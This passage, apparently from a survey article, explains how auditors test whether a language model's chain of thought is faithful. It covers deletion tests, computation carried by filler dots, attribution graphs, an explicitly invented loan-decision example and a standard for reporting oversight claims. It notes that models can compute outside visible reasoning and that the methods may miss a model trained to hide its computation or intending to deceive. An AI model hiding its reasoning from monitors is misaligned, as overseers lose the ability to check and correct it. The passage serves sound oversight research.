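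Estimates of how much reasoning is decorative depend heavily on the test. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) found that about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps had almost no causal effect on the answer. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined four models deciding whether to refuse a request and classified the large majority of their reasoning segments as performative.

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, deleted one sentence of reasoning at a time in 16 models. This changed o4-mini's answer 74% to 88% of the time on five of six tasks, but changed GPT-5.4's answer only 0.1% of the time when the task was to judge whether a review was positive. They call GPT-5.4's reasoning decorative. However, any one of its sentences was enough to recover the answer 98% of the time, so the low figure may only mean that the sentences repeat one another. The test can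 be misleading. Kimi-K2.5's accuracy on maths problems was 2% without reasoning and 96% with it, but deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

Removing all the reasoning at once can mislead too. Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a hint in the prompt had changed the answer. Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint's influence in 89% of cases and a distilled DeepSeek model in 54%. Yet blocking the answer's access to the reasoning had a larger effect on the DeepSeek model, which would make its reasoning look more faithful. The fraction of the gradient that fell on reasoning tokens ranked the models in the same order as their acknowledgment rates. This is mild support for a share-like measure, since two models can be ranked in only two ways.

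An auditor will usually have to run faithfulness tests, because developers publish little about them. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set.

### Reasoning carried by dots

Models can also compute at tokens whose text is meaningless. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed filler, such as a row of dots, between a question and its answer. This raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations, and from 54% to about 72% on questions that add a number to a remembered fact. However, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that on four-digit multiplication, some kinds of filler slightly helped Qwen3-235B and others reduced its accuracy to nearly zero.

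With filler dots present, DeepSeek V3 moved much of its attention from the question to the dots, which attended to the question. A graph of visible tokens would therefore give the dots much of the credit. Suppose a question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon, and the answer takes 20% of its input from the question and 80% from dots that draw only on the question. The path sum traces all of the credit to the question, 80% of it through the dots. But the model had to retrieve 74 and 6 and add them, and neither number appears in the graph. Each link records how much one token influenced another, and a token's text, in this case a dot, is the graph's only description of the information it passed on.

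To find what the dots carried, Brauer and colleagues converted the internal vectors at the dots into the words and numbers they most resembled. Another language model then picked out the likely intermediate values from the resulting list and was correct in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the task and model. The answer also depended on what the dots carried. When the researchers copied the vectors at the dots from one question's run into another's, the first question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidate tokens, and the model gave it as its answer 13% of the time.

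These tasks have intermediate values that are easy to name, and the method needs access to the model's internals. It may not work for something like an intention to deceive, or for a model trained to hide its computation.

### Checking a step from its internal graph

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace internal features, so they can show more of what happens within a step. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, used such graphs to detect mistakes. They built a pruned graph for each reasoning step that Llama 3.1 8B wrote, then trained a classifier on properties of the graphs, such as the number of active features and the spread of influence among them, to predict whether each step was correct.

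The table gives the probability, in percent, that each method ranks a randomly chosen wrong step as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50.

| Task | Internal graphs | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 |
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 62.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors, but not enough for routine checking. If the classifier were set to catch 95% of the wrong steps in the school maths problems, it would also flag 80% of the correct ones. It also transferred poorly, scoring 57.0 on GSM8K after training on arithmetic alone, lower than the best of the other methods.

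In one case, the graph also helped explain an error. When evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model multiplied 7 by 14 before adding the last 7. The researchers switched off an unusually active feature associated with multiplication, and the model then added first and reached the correct answer, 147. Zhao and colleagues think the method requires too much computation to be a practical verifier. It also checks whether a step is correct, but the auditor needs to know whether the step affected the answer, and a correct step may not have.

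### A loan decision from start to finish

Suppose a bank forbids its model to consider religion, and the model receives this prompt (all the results below are invented):

- **Rule:** Debt payments of up to 40% of income are acceptable.
- **Income:** The applicant earns $5,000 a month.
- **Debts:** She pays $1,900 a month on existing debts.
- **Church:** She volunteers at her church.

The model writes "Debt payments are 38% of income" (the ratio step), then "This is within the limit, but it leaves too little margin" (the margin step), and answers "Reject". The auditor uses sentences as nodes and deletes one at a time, keeping the rest fixed. The drops in log-probability are:

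| Text scored | Rule | Income | Debts | Church | Ratio step | Margin step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio step | 1.00 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0 | | |
| Margin step | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 3.00 | |
| Answer | −0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.60 |

After CAGE's clipping and normalisation, the answer's shares are 0.75 from the margin step, 0.20 from the ratio step and 0.05 from the church sentence. Summing over the paths then gives debts 32.5% of the credit, the rule 29%, income 26% and church 12.5%.

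The untraced remainder is zero. If the auditor had stopped after one hop, 45% would still be assigned to the ratio step. The rule would lead with 24.5%, and debts would have only 10%, less than the church sentence.

Some of the credit probably belongs to the model's own judgement, because the rule accepts a ratio of 38% and nothing in the prompt says that the margin is too small. The second row of this table assigns half of the margin step's input to the model. The last three rows change the treatment of negative scores or the size of the nodes:

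| Calculation | Rule | Income | Debts | Church | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.0% | 26.0% | 32.5% | 12.5% | – |
| Half of margin step from the model | 15.5% | 17.0% | 21.3% | 8.8% | 37.5% |
| Negative score kept, rows divided by absolute sums | 3.2% | 20.8% | 26.0% | 10.0% | – |
| Whole trace as one node | 19.8% | 31.7% | 39.6% | 9.0% | – |
| Margin step split into its two clauses | 21.5% | 26.0% | 32.5% | 20.0% | – |

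The sentence about debts has the highest figure of any prompt sentence in every case. The rule's figure drops to 3.2% when the auditor keeps its negative score, because the rule helped produce the reasoning but counted against the rejection. The figures are then signed influences and don't add up to 100%. The church sentence gets 9% if the whole trace is one node and 20% if each clause is a node. It influenced only the clause about too little margin, which the answer relied on, and larger nodes mix that clause with the rest of the reasoning.

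The auditor next deletes the leading input, debts, and has the model reason again from the start. Two further changes to the prompt help to interpret the result:

| Prompt | Rejections in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Original | 580 |
| Debts deleted | 710 |
| Debts changed to $1,000 | 30 |
| Church changed to public library | 490 |

Deleting the leading input, the sentence about the applicant's debts, makes rejection more likely because the model treats unknown debts as a risk. Lowering the debts to $1,000 nearly eliminates rejections, so the amount still matters a great deal. Changing the church to a library lowers the rejection rate by 9 points, about four standard errors.

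Finally, the auditor changes "too little margin" to "a comfortable margin" and leaves the rest of the trace as it was. Rejections fall from 800 to 50 in 1,000 runs, so the answer depends on that step. But the trace is incomplete, because it omits the church sentence, which made that step more likely.

### What the auditor may write

*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reporting standard for such claims. The auditor specifies what the claim is about and which records the evidence comes from, then marks each link in the argument as supported, unsupported or assumed. A conclusion that rests on an assumption is justified only if that assumption is true.

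In their test on software security, three language models acted as a jury and saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer. The jury reviewed analyses from three models and labelled only 4 of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. Proof that a model used its reasoning would therefore not guarantee that a reviewer could spot errors in that reasoning.

Applied to the loan, the standard gives:

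| Statement | May the auditor write it? |
|---|---|
| Changing the church to a library lowered the rejection rate from 58% to 49%. | Yes. The auditor measured this. |
| The church sentence made rejection more likely. | Conditionally. This assumes that the library didn't count in the applicant's favour, which other replacements could test. |
| Debts were the largest source in the prompt for this rejection. | Conditionally. It held in every full calculation, but all of them rely on the deletion scores and on constant proportions within each node. |
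| Once the model had written its reasoning, the answer depended on the clause about too little margin. | Yes. Editing the clause reversed most of the decisions. |
| Religion accounted for 12.5% of the decision. | No. The figure ranges from 9% to 20% with the size of the nodes alone. |
| Religion played no part, because the reasoning doesn't mention it. | No. The library runs are evidence against this. |
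| The model would have approved the loan if the debts had been left out. | No. Rejections became more common. |
| The model discriminates against churchgoers. | No. The auditor tested one application. |

To support a claim about how the model treats churchgoers in general, the auditor would have to repeat the church comparison on many applications, as Arcuschin and colleagues did with 2,500. Before describing any difference as discrimination, the auditor would also have to judge which factors a lender may consider, which can't be determined from the shares or the reruns.
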